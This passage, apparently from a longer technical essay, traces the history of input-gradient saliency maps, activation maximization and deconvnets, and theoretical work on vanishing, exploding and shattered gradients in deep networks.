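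They tested this on artificial data with four inputs, the last of which affected neither output. The method identified the useless input, and a network with the other three reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. In a harder test with 20 inputs and noisy data, the method ranked two inputs with a real but weak influence below some that had none.

Zurada and colleagues also plotted the average sensitivities over the course of training. In the small test, the sensitivities started low, and then some grew while others sank. When the researchers deliberately removed an input that the network needed, the error stayed near 0.25 instead of reaching the target of 0.001, and the sensitivities stayed low as well. Although this plot of input gradients during a failing run looks very much like a training diagnostic, the researchers had caused the failure themselves, and they concluded that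 sensitivities are meaningful only in a well-trained network.

By then, the term "saliency" was applied to inputs as well as weights. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey from later in the decade, contrasted measures of input saliency based on derivatives with measures based on the size of the weights leaving each input.

### A saliency map of the brain

In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) took the definition of saliency from pruning, applied it to inputs and displayed the result as a picture. They used PET scans, which are three-dimensional images that indirectly measure brain activity. Eight people were each scanned eight times while moving their eyes at eight different rates, and a network learned to predict the rate from the scan. A second set of 64 scans came from people who were either resting or doing a finger exercise, and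 another network learned to tell the two apart. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the brain the networks relied on.

Each scan in the eye-movement set had 34,863 active voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, which was more than 500 times the number of scans. Mørch and colleagues therefore described each scan as a mixture of a small number of basis images, derived from the scans, and trained the network on the proportions. The saliency map converted the result back into voxels.

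They defined the saliency of a voxel as the change in the cost function when that voxel is removed, and cited *Optimal Brain Damage* for the term. Strictly, this requires retraining the network once for every voxel. But neighbouring voxels carry much the same information, so they argued that removing one would hardly alter the best weights. They left out the retraining and expanded the cost as a Taylor series. With the basis images multiplied out, the first-order part is, up to a constant factor,

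saliency of voxel i ≈ Σⱼ eⱼ xⱼᵢ gⱼᵢ, where gⱼᵢ = Σₐ Wₐ (1 − hₐⱼ²) vₐᵢ.

The first sum runs over the scans. For scan j, eⱼ is the target minus the prediction, xⱼᵢ is the value of voxel i, and hₐⱼ is the output of the tanh hidden unit a. The total weight from voxel i to that hidden unit is vₐᵢ, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output is Wₐ. The input gradient of the network's output is gⱼᵢ. The 1995 map therefore multiplies the input gradient by the input and by the prediction error, then adds the products over all the scans. It describes how the network handles the task as a whole rather than one person's scan.

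The factor 1 − hₐⱼ² is again the slope of tanh, so if all the hidden units are saturated on some scan, that scan contributes almost nothing to the map. The estimate can then be badly wrong. For example, a network consisting of one tanh unit with a single input of 1 and a weight of 5 outputs 0.9999, and removing the input brings the output to 0. The slope of tanh there is 0.00018, so the first-order estimate of the drop is 5 × 0.00018, or about 0.0009, which is about 1,100 times too small.

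With tens of thousands of inputs, the approximation was much more accurate. Mørch and colleagues compared it with the change in cost from actually deleting each voxel without retraining, and the maps were almost identical. On a single slice of the brain, sampled at nine resolutions, the approximation improved as the number of voxels grew. Mørch and colleagues did not discuss saturation, and their comparison could not have revealed it. When thousands of voxels together hold a unit at its limit, deleting any one of them leaves it there, so the true change and the estimate are both close to zero. The definition itself covers only the deletion of one voxel at a time.

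When an unpruned network is trained to an exact minimum of the cost, the formula's first-order terms cancel over the scans for every voxel, much as the gradient drops out of *Optimal Brain Damage*. Pruning fixes some weights at zero, which stops the cancellation. The researchers noted that pruning could also make some estimates negative, and they counted those as zero.

The map for eye movements had its largest cluster in the visual cortex, and the map for the finger exercise highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex. Established statistical methods had given a similar result on the same eye-movement data. This agreement is good evidence that the map showed regions involved in the task, which was what the brain researchers needed, but it is weaker evidence about the network, since any reasonable summary of these scans might have highlighted the same regions.

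### Explaining one prediction

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that most methods for ranking inputs, including the pruning of network inputs, gave one ranking for the whole dataset. An input that matters on average may be irrelevant to the case at hand. For a classifier with two classes, they defined the explanation vector of an example x₀ as the gradient of the predicted probability p of the positive class:

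η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀.

The formula contains neither the target nor the prediction error, so it can explain a wrong prediction as readily as a right one. It also keeps its sign, which shows whether increasing an input would raise or lower the probability. Some classifiers output only a label, which can't be differentiated. For these, Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of a smooth approximation to the classifier, which estimates the probability of each class from the labels the classifier gives to nearby examples.

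The researchers used no neural networks in their experiments. In one, a support vector machine told handwritten 2s from 8s in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Displayed as images, its explanation vectors showed which strokes to add to a 2, and which to erase, to make it an 8. In a larger test, a Gaussian process classifier predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, from counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers ranked the substructures by averaging the explanation vectors over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic came near the top, with an average rank of 19, and the five known to counteract toxicity had an average rank of 138. The individual vectors also reflected a known exception, that epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic but not in steroids. The gradient was just below zero for almost all the steroids that contained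 epoxides. The classifier was never given this chemical knowledge, so these results support the explanations.

Baehrens and colleagues showed that the gradient can be zero even where a feature decides the class. In their example, three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Horizontal position alone decides the class, but the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the probability peaks there. The second derivatives can still show that the horizontal direction matters, though not whether to move left or right. Where the probability is completely flat, their only remedy was to use a smoother approximation of the classifier. They also suggested averaging the gradients in a small box around an example to reduce the influence of outliers, seven years before SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of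 several noisy copies of an image. Zero gradients were therefore a known problem for explanations by 2010, even in classifiers that had no layers for a gradient to vanish through.

Three years later, Simonyan and colleagues computed gradients in a deep convolutional network with eight layers of weights, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They aimed to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a class. Their method computed the gradient with one backward pass and took its largest magnitude over the colour channels at each pixel. For the published maps, they averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique.

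Simonyan et al. used logits rather than probabilities. Their explanation concerns the other half of their paper, in which they generated images that maximize the score of a class. The softmax makes the classes compete, so changing an image can raise the probability of "dog" merely by lowering the scores of other classes. Maximizing the logit keeps the search on the class in question. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less clear. They did not mention that the gradient of the probability shrinks as the network becomes confident, though it is easy today to misread their choice as a precaution against this saturation.

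Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects. For each of the network's five most likely classes, they took the most salient 5 percent of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30 percent as a sample of the background. A standard segmentation algorithm extended these samples to the rest of the image by colour, and a box around the largest connected region served as the predicted location. In the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4 percent, the share of test images for which none of the five guesses had both the right class and an adequate box. The winner's error was 29.9 percent, but its network was trained on boxes drawn by people, while this one was trained only on class labels. The team's own 2012 entry had used such boxes and had an error of 50.0 percent. The maps clearly contain information about where objects are, but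 it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the result, because the colour segmentation filled in the parts of each object that the map had missed.

### Who cited whom

The main papers differ in what they were for and in how much they have to do with difficulties in training.

| Work | Stated purpose | Connection to training difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky | Smaller networks, faster learning, description by rules | Local minima and slow learning in small networks |
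| Le Cun and colleagues | Smaller networks that generalize better | Reuse of a method for speeding up backpropagation |
| Zurada | Fewer inputs | Faster training without the surplus inputs |
| Mørch and colleagues | Interpretation of models of brain scans | A remark that preprocessing the inputs can help training |
| Baehrens and colleagues | Explanation of single predictions | None |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Visualization and localization of objects | None |

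The citations form two largely separate lines. One runs from *Optimal Brain Damage* to the brain maps of 1995. Solla, who co-wrote *Optimal Brain Damage*, later worked on the statistics of saliencies with Hansen and Lautrup, who co-wrote the 1995 paper. The other line runs from Baehrens and colleagues to Simonyan and colleagues. Neither of their papers cites the 1995 map or Zurada's sensitivity matrix, and Simonyan and colleagues did not say where they had found the word "saliency". The two groups may have known of the earlier work without citing it, but they could also have reached the input gradient independently, since it is the obvious way to measure the effect of a small change in the input.

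Later accounts tend to begin with the second line. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021) starts its history of gradient-based maps in 2013. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) credits Simonyan and colleagues with first proposing saliency maps to explain the decisions of convolutional networks on images, a claim that is defensible because it is so specific. The older name, "Sensitivity Analysis", also survived. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses it for nearly the same map, with the colour channels combined by a sum of squares.

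Neither line of work grew out of the study of vanishing gradients. The papers of 1995, 2010 and 2013 cite neither Hochreiter's thesis nor the 1994 proof by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, and the last two do not cite Glorot and Bengio either. The fields were nonetheless in contact. Müller, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had also co-written "Efficient BackProp" (1998), a widely used guide to training neural networks, with LeCun. The 2010 paper cites that guide, but only on pruning inputs and on interactions between inputs.

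## Were early visualisation methods used to study why deep networks trained badly?

Research on training problems and research on visualization overlapped most at the University of Montreal. Bengio co-wrote the 1994 proof about vanishing gradients, the 2010 diagnosis of saturated layers, and the paper that introduced activation maximization, a way of picturing what a unit deep inside a network responds to. The Montreal group used these pictures when it investigated why deep networks trained so much better after unsupervised pre-training. In 2013, two researchers at New York University used another kind of picture to find and correct faults in a leading image classifier. In both cases the pictures helped people judge what a network had learned but revealed little about its gradients.

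### Activation maximization

A unit in the first layer is easy to picture, because it has one weight per pixel and the weights themselves form an image, called a filter. Units in higher layers take their input from other units, so their weights do not form an image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the image that excites such a unit most. They kept the network's weights θ fixed and looked for

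x* = the image x that maximizes h(θ, x), among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h is the activation of the chosen unit and ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without this constraint, the search could often raise the activation simply by making the pixel values larger.

Activation maximization creates a new image, starting from random pixel values between 0 and 1. A backward pass computes the derivative of the hidden unit's activation h with respect to every pixel, and the pixels are moved a small step in the direction of this gradient. The image is then rescaled to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and the cycle repeats until the activation hardly rises. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but it is taken for a class instead of a hidden unit and displayed once, for a real photograph.

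"Activation" here means the unit's total input, before the sigmoid. For a first-layer unit with weights w, this is w·x + b, and the image of norm ρ that maximizes it is ρw/‖w‖, the unit's own filter rescaled. Because the sigmoid is an increasing function, maximizing its output would in principle give the same image. But the gradient would then be multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, which is close to zero when the unit is saturated, so the search would hardly move if the random starting image saturated the unit. Maximizing the total input keeps the chosen unit's saturation out of the gradient, though Erhan and colleagues did not give this as their reason.

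The slopes of the units below remain in it. For a second-layer unit with incoming weights v, above a first layer with weights W, the gradient is

∂h/∂x = vᵀ D W,

where D again holds the first-layer slopes. Lee and colleagues had used a simpler method in 2008, picturing a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, vᵀW, with no slopes at all. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that the gradient follows this combined filter roughly, provided that the first-layer units do not saturate. Suppose that two first-layer units have equal weights in v, and that one has a total input of 0 and the other of 5. Their slopes are 0.25 and about 0.0066, so the second filter counts about 38 times less in the gradient than in the weighted sum. This was the paper's only mention of saturation, and it concerned whether two kinds of picture would look alike. It had nothing to do with whether the network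 could learn.

The group tried activation maximization on two kinds of network with three hidden layers. In a deep belief network, each layer learns a probability model of the outputs of the layer below. In a stack of denoising autoencoders, each layer learns to restore its input from a corrupted copy. The group trained the networks on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits and 100,000 patches of natural images, each patch 12 by 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same image. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many separate peaks. Each image mostly excited the unit it was made for. Some of the third-layer images for digits looked like whole digits, and some units trained on natural images responded to corners.

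One of these results did help to judge whether training had worked. On natural images, the deep belief network's first-layer filters looked less convincing than the tidy edge detectors of the denoising autoencoders, but its second-layer images included both edge detectors and gratings. Erhan and colleagues remarked that they might have dismissed the model if they had looked only at its first layer. But their digit pictures came from networks that had not yet been trained with labels, so the pictures could not show what goes wrong when a deep classifier fails to train. Erhan and colleagues left that question for later, and hoped to use the pictures to understand differences in test error and the influence of pre-training.

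The search also failed to settle on a single image when the patches were larger (20 by 20 pixels), which the researchers attributed to the greater complexity of the data. For photographs, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, described the usual results as collections of extreme pixel values and fine repeated patterns that look nothing like natural images. They suggested that the scale of the weights might be partly responsible. In networks trained on ImageNet, the five first-layer filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns only 5.4. Later layers may therefore need larger weights on the fine-pattern filters for them to have any effect. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so each step would add too much fine detail. If this explanation is right,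 the gradient can give a distorted picture even in a network that trained well. Yosinski and colleagues obtained more recognizable images by blurring the image every few steps and shrinking its pixel values, among other corrections.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits the Montreal group with introducing activation maximization.

### Why did pre-training help?

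The same Montreal group ran large experiments on training itself. *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2009) reported the first results, and *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) extended them. Earlier comparisons had used only a few random starts, so a lucky or unlucky start could have decided the outcome. The group trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST digits, using 400 random starts for each design.

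With pre-training, the test error fell steadily as the networks grew from one hidden layer to four. Without it, the error rose after two layers, and the results varied more and more between initialisations. Networks with five hidden layers did not train successfully without pre-training, and even with it they did worse than networks with four.

Erhan and colleagues did not report the size of the gradient at each layer, although vanishing gradients are an obvious possible cause of the difficulty, since these networks used sigmoid units. They wrote instead that a lower layer has to supply what the upper layers will eventually need while those layers are still changing. They also wrote that a deep network is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution, which they called an "apparent local minimum" because they could not be sure it was a true one.

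Pre-training might help only by giving the weights better sizes. To test this, the researchers pre-trained a network, made a histogram of the weights in each layer, and drew new weights at random from the histograms. The new weights had roughly the same distribution of sizes as the pre-trained ones but none of their structure. The table gives the average test errors on MNIST, in percent.

| Hidden layers | Usual random weights | Random weights with pre-trained sizes | Pre-trained weights |
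|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.37 |

With two hidden layers, the better weight sizes gave only a fifth of the improvement that pre-training gave, and the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that pre-training does more than rescale the weights. It is not much evidence about vanishing gradients, because a network with one or two hidden layers has few slopes to multiply together. The researchers did not report the same test for five hidden layers, where training had failed. Glorot and Bengio soon found that the scale of the initial weights made a large difference to tanh networks of that depth.

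Another experiment in the 2009 paper was more relevant to gradients. It found that pre-training the first layer alone gave most of the benefit. We would expect this if the gradient fades before it reaches the bottom of the network, because pre-training gives the first layer useful weights without relying on that gradient. In 2010, Erhan and colleagues only partly reproduced the result. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on an almost unlimited supply of distorted digits, the large gain required pre-training the bottom two layers, not just the first. On ordinary MNIST, pre-training more layers left the network with a higher training error. They called the results ambiguous about whether the lower layers were the hard ones to train.

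Their main conclusion was that pre-training acts as a regularizer, meaning it steers the network towards solutions that work better on new data, even if they fit the training data less well. When they compared networks at the same training error, the pre-trained ones had lower test error. Pre-training also harmed networks with very small layers, as an additional constraint would. An experiment from 2007 had suggested that pre-training made it easier to reduce training error. When they repeated it without stopping training early, the pre-trained networks ended with higher training error and lower test error.

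However, after 10 million training examples, a pre-trained network also had a lower error on those examples, which looks like better optimization. Erhan and colleagues tried to explain both results with one mechanism. Pre-training enlarges the weights, which makes a sigmoid network more nonlinear and gives its loss surface more peaks, troughs and plateaus. Gradient descent then can't move the weights far, so they stay in the region where pre-training put them. On this account, pre-training helps partly because the loss surface is hard to cross.

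### Comparing features by eye

Activation maximization provided some of the evidence for this account. In 2010, Erhan and colleagues used it to visualize units from the three hidden layers of a deep belief network trained on distorted digits, after pre-training and again after 7.5 million supervised updates. They also visualized units from a network trained only with supervision. In the pre-trained network, first-layer units responded to strokes, second-layer units to parts of digits and third-layer units to whole digits. The network without pre-training had recognizable local features in its first layer, but the images for its second and third layers were hard to interpret.

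Fine-tuning with labels hardly changed the look of the pre-trained network's first layer and changed the third layer most. The researchers took this as a sign that pre-training had locked the network into one region of parameter space. A vanishing gradient could produce the same pattern by leaving the lowest layer with the smallest updates, and so could a first layer that was already good enough to need no correction. The comparison between layers is also uneven, because an image for a third-layer unit depends on the weights of all three layers. It could therefore change more than a first-layer filter even if every layer had changed by the same amount. The pictures could not separate these explanations, but the gradient norm of each layer during training would have helped.

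The researchers made these comparisons by eye. They had no score for how interpretable a picture was, and they acknowledged that one image per unit does not show the range of patterns the unit responds to. The pictures also could not show the effect of the random initialisation, because networks with different starting weights had learned features that looked alike. To study that effect, the researchers combined each network's outputs on all the test images into one long list, and plotted the lists as points on a plane at successive stages of training. The 50 pre-trained networks stayed in a small region, well apart from the 50 without pre-training.

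Other work from the period used visualisation for the same purpose. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* compares pre-trained hidden units with random ones and describes the pre-trained units as more meaningful, although random units are a weak baseline. Erhan's talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* presented new tools for visualising the changes to an image that a unit ignores, and recommended them for comparing pre-training methods. Glorot and Bengio cited the pre-training research as part of the explanation, but based their own diagnosis on measurements of activations and gradients.

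The question of why deep networks trained badly soon became less pressing. Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that deep networks of ReLUs could reach their best performance without unsupervised pre-training when they had enough labelled data.

### The deconvolutional network

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet classification competition with a ReLU network with eight layers of weights. Its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that nobody understood why such networks worked so well, which reduced the search for better ones to trial and error. They wanted a tool that could show features developing during training and help diagnose problems.

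In a convolutional network, each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The results for one filter form a feature map, and the distance between successive positions is the stride. After some layers, max pooling shrinks the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

Zeiler and Fergus traced a single activation back to the pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the classifier's operations in reverse. They first passed an image through the classifier and recorded the position of each maximum in the pooling layers. They then chose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. At each layer on the way back to the pixels, the deconvnet returns each value to the recorded position of its maximum, sets negative values to zero, and applies the transposed filters,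 which spread each value over the patch of the layer below that had produced it. The result resembles a fragment of the original image and shows the pattern that activated the chosen unit.

The deconvnet returns values to the positions of the maxima and applies transposed filters, exactly as backpropagation does at these layers. As Zeiler and Fergus explained in the 2014 version of the paper, it differs from a true gradient in how it treats ReLUs and in omitting a normalization step. At a ReLU, backpropagation passes the gradient if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores the forward pass there and passes the returning signal if that signal is itself positive. The four possible cases are as follows.

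| Input on the forward pass | Signal returning from above | Passed on by the gradient | Passed on by the deconvnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule and found the pictures much less clear. (Guided backpropagation, a later method, applies both rules.) The deconvnet is poorly suited to finding blocked gradients because it lets a positive signal pass through a ReLU that is switched off, whereas the gradient stops there (third row of the table). A clear deconvnet picture is therefore not evidence that a useful gradient could follow the same path.

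Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by sliding a grey square across several photographs and measuring how the network responded. When the square covered the region shown in a feature's picture, that feature map's activity fell sharply. But the pictures did not always show what mattered for the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the probability of the correct class, "car wheel", depended mostly on the wheel.

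### Faults in two image classifiers

While training their own version of the network, Zeiler and Fergus found that a few first-layer filters grew until they dominated the rest. They fixed this by scaling any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1 back down to that limit. They called this crucial, especially in the first layer, where the pixel values ranged from about −128 to 128.

Zeiler and Fergus found other faults in the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. Its first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, and some looked "dead". The second-layer pictures showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. The first-layer filters were 11 pixels wide and moved 4 pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus made them 7 pixels wide and moved them 2 pixels at a time. The new network had more distinctive first-layer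 filters, fewer dead ones and no visible aliasing.

The new network also classified images better. Its top-5 error on the validation images was 16.5 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for a copy of the original network. The top-1 error, which counts only the network's first guess, fell from 40.5 to 38.4 percent. A combination of six networks reached a top-5 test error of 14.8 percent. Yosinski and colleagues later cited this work as a case in which visualization led directly to a better design.

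Zeiler and Fergus also restored some connections in the third, fourth and fifth layers, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had left out when they split their network between two graphics processors. The case is a good example, but it does not show how much each change helped, because Zeiler and Fergus did not report separate results for the filter width, the stride, the limit on the weights or the restored connections. The first-layer faults were also visible in the filters themselves, so only the aliasing in the second layer needed a deconvnet to reveal it.

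The aliasing and the missing range of patterns were caused by the network's architecture. A stride of 4 discards detail that neither better gradient flow nor different initial weights would restore.

The dominant filters had more to do with gradients. The gradient for a first-layer weight has the pixel value as a factor, so pixel values of 100 or more can produce very large updates. That would explain why the limit on the weights mattered most in the first layer, though Zeiler and Fergus reported no gradients that could confirm it. Their limit resembles gradient clipping, but it constrains the weights after an update instead of the update itself.

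The dead filters are harder to classify. A ReLU whose input is negative for every image receives no gradient, so it can't recover by itself. But Zeiler and Fergus used "dead" to describe how the filters looked, and did not say whether the units ever activated. A network with smaller filters and a smaller stride had fewer dead filters, which suggests that the architecture was at least partly responsible.

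Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to follow features through training, at eight points from epoch 1 to epoch 64. Features in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. They concluded that training should continue until the upper layers have settled. If the gradient had been vanishing on its way down, the lower layers should have been the slower ones to learn. A layer that received no gradient would also look settled, but it would still show its initial random patterns, and the lower layers had learned edges and corners.

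Depth had become an advantage by then. When Zeiler and Fergus removed two middle layers from their copy of the original network and retrained it, the top-5 validation error rose from 18.1 to 22.1 percent. Removing the two large layers near the output instead raised it to 22.4 percent. Removing all four raised it to 50.1 percent. The top-1 training error also doubled, from 35.1 to 71.1 percent, so the shallow network could not fit even the images it was trained on.

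## Can the gradient at the input show whether a network can be trained?

Starting in 2013, several groups of theorists tried to use a network's random initial weights to predict whether it would learn. They studied the input-output Jacobian, whose rows are the input gradients that saliency maps display, but they analyzed it as a matrix rather than displaying it as an image. Some of the quantities they computed from it predicted training speed well, but a saliency map shows almost none of them.

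### Why the average gradient is not enough

Glorot and Bengio, who had measured the Jacobians of single layers, chose initial weights that keep the average size of the error signal steady. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that the signal can still be very uneven when its average size is steady. They studied deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, so the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices. They trained networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. With Glorot and Bengio's scaling, deeper networks needed more updates to reach a fixed training error. When each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, the number of updates did not grow with depth.

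The difference comes from the singular values of the Jacobian, which are its stretching factors. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. A random Gaussian matrix with the right variance preserves length only on average. As more such matrices are multiplied together, most of the product's singular values shrink towards zero while a few become large. An error signal in one of the many shrunken directions vanishes on its way back, even though the average signal does not.

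Saxe and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, dynamical isometry, in which as many singular values of the Jacobian as possible lie close to a single moderate value, usually set to 1 in later work. They noted that the penalty Pascanu and colleagues added to keep error signals steady partly promotes the same condition.

Pre-training approximately met this condition in the linear networks, which then learned as fast as they did with orthogonal weights. This supports the view that pre-training makes optimization easier, which the Montreal experiments had left unclear. But the argument requires the main directions of variation in the inputs to match those that matter for the task, and Saxe and colleagues did not expect it to hold fully for nonlinear networks.

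In one experiment, the orthogonal weights of an untrained tanh network with 100 layers of 1,000 units were multiplied by a common factor. When the factor was below 1, the network's singular values became extremely small. At 1, a substantial share of them stayed within a moderate range through all 100 layers. At 1.1, the spread was wider but still mild compared with that of a linear network with Gaussian weights.

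### Tanh, ReLU and 200 layers

Pennington and colleagues worked out the full distribution of singular values for very wide nonlinear networks. The average squared singular value after L layers is χᴸ, where

χ = (layer width × variance of each weight) × average squared slope of the activation function.

Theorists call χ = 1 the edge of chaos because a network pushes nearby inputs apart when χ is above 1 and draws them together when χ is below 1. At χ = 1, gradients neither vanish nor explode on average, but networks can still differ greatly in their largest singular value.

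The formula for this value is simple when the slope is always 0 or 1, as it is for ReLU and for hard tanh, a straight line cut off at −1 and 1. If p is the fraction of units with a slope of 1, the weights are orthogonal and χ = 1, the largest singular value satisfies, for deep networks,

s²ₘₐₓ ≈ ((1 − p)/p) × 2.718 × L.

In a random ReLU network, half of the units are off, so p = 1/2 and s²ₘₐₓ grows in proportion to depth. At 200 layers, sₘₐₓ is about 23. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because it doesn't change which units are off. In a hard tanh network, smaller signals keep more units on the linear part of the activation function. If 99.5 percent of units are on that part, sₘₐₓ at 200 layers is only about 1.65. ReLU networks therefore cannot achieve dynamical isometry. Tanh-like networks can if their weights are orthogonal, but not if they are Gaussian.

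Pennington and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with networks 200 layers deep and 400 units wide. They compared a nearly linear tanh network, a more nonlinear tanh network and a ReLU network, all at χ = 1, and tuned the learning rate for each of four optimizers. The nearly linear tanh network with orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network. Replacing its orthogonal weights with Gaussian ones slowed it considerably but made little difference to the other two networks, as the theory predicted. This comparison of orthogonal and Gaussian weights is the most convincing in the experiment because the activation function and the average squared singular value were the same for both.

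They also followed the singular values during training. Isometry at the start lasted for some time, but a network with slightly larger signals had more even singular values later on, learned faster and reached a higher test accuracy than one that started with perfect isometry. None of these networks had the skip connections that most very deep networks now use, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

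### Narrow layers

The calculations of Pennington and colleagues assume infinitely wide layers. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, asked what happens at ordinary widths, in fully connected ReLU networks whose weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. The average square of each entry of the Jacobian is then 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of inputs to the network, however deep the network is. The fluctuations around that average depend on the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden-layer widths,

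β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … .

Hanin proved that the average fourth power of an entry Z, which measures how widely its square varies, lies between two exponentials:

(2/n₀²) e^(β/2) ≤ average of Z⁴ ≤ (6m/n₀²) e^(6mβ).

Here m depends on the shape of the weight distribution and equals 3 for Gaussian weights. The fluctuations therefore grow exponentially with β, which is 50/25 = 2 for fifty hidden layers of 25 units each and 50/500 = 0.1 for fifty layers of 500 units each.

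Hanin's bounds are far apart, but *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) gives the approximate distribution. Suppose we change the input slightly in a fixed direction, measure how far the output moves, and divide by the root-mean-square movement over all random initializations. With Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the square of this ratio is roughly normal, with mean −5β/2 and variance 5β. If we count only the hidden layers, the two networks compare as follows.

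| Hidden layers | β | Median movement | Range covering about two-thirds of random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers of 25 units | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| 50 layers of 500 units | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.62 to 1.26 |

The root-mean-square movement is 1 in both cases. In the narrow network, a few initializations with enormous gradients keep it at 1, while the gradient has largely vanished in most of the others. When β is large, the squared entries also vary widely within a single network, as Hanin proved, so no single learning rate can suit all the weights.

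An experiment by Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, supports the theory. They trained fully connected networks of many shapes on MNIST, 100 times each, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20 percent accuracy, twice the rate of guessing. The sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths predicted the number of passes well. For a fixed number of layers and units, this sum is smallest when the layers are equally wide. For example, two layers of 50 units give 0.04, while layers of 10 and 90 give 0.11. Hanin's theorem covers one fixed input at a time and requires independent weights, so it does not apply directly to convolutional, residual or recurrent networks.

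*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) extended the analysis to many other activation functions and found that the ratio of depth to width acts as the network's effective depth. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) used the difference between typical and average gradients to derive a rule for choosing the weights. If each layer multiplies the squared gradient by either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average squared gradient stays the same, but in a typical network the squared gradient shrinks by 1 percent every two layers. In tanh networks 64 units wide, at the setting that is correct for infinite width, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output. A slightly larger weight variance raised this to 0.83. At this width, the rule gave higher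 accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than the standard rules at their usual settings. The advantage was small in shallow networks and large in deep ones, where most of the standard rules failed.

### Shattered gradients

By 2017, better initial weights and batch normalization had largely solved the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients. Batch normalization rescales each unit's input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of examples. Yet residual networks, which use skip connections, still outperformed equally deep networks without them. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues plotted input gradients to look for the reason.

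"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) examines untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per hidden layer, computing the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually with the input, like a random walk. In a plain 24-layer network, it resembled white noise, so the gradient at one point gave almost no information about the gradient at the next. The paper calls such gradients shattered, and these had neither vanished nor exploded. The gradients of a 50-layer residual network fell between these two cases.

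The rate of shattering follows from counting paths. An input gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that half of the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each layer then halves the correlation, so it falls as 1/2ᴸ in a network with L layers.

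| Network | Correlation between gradients at two typical inputs | Value at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, without batch normalization | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, with batch normalization | roughly in proportion to 1/√L | 0.1 |
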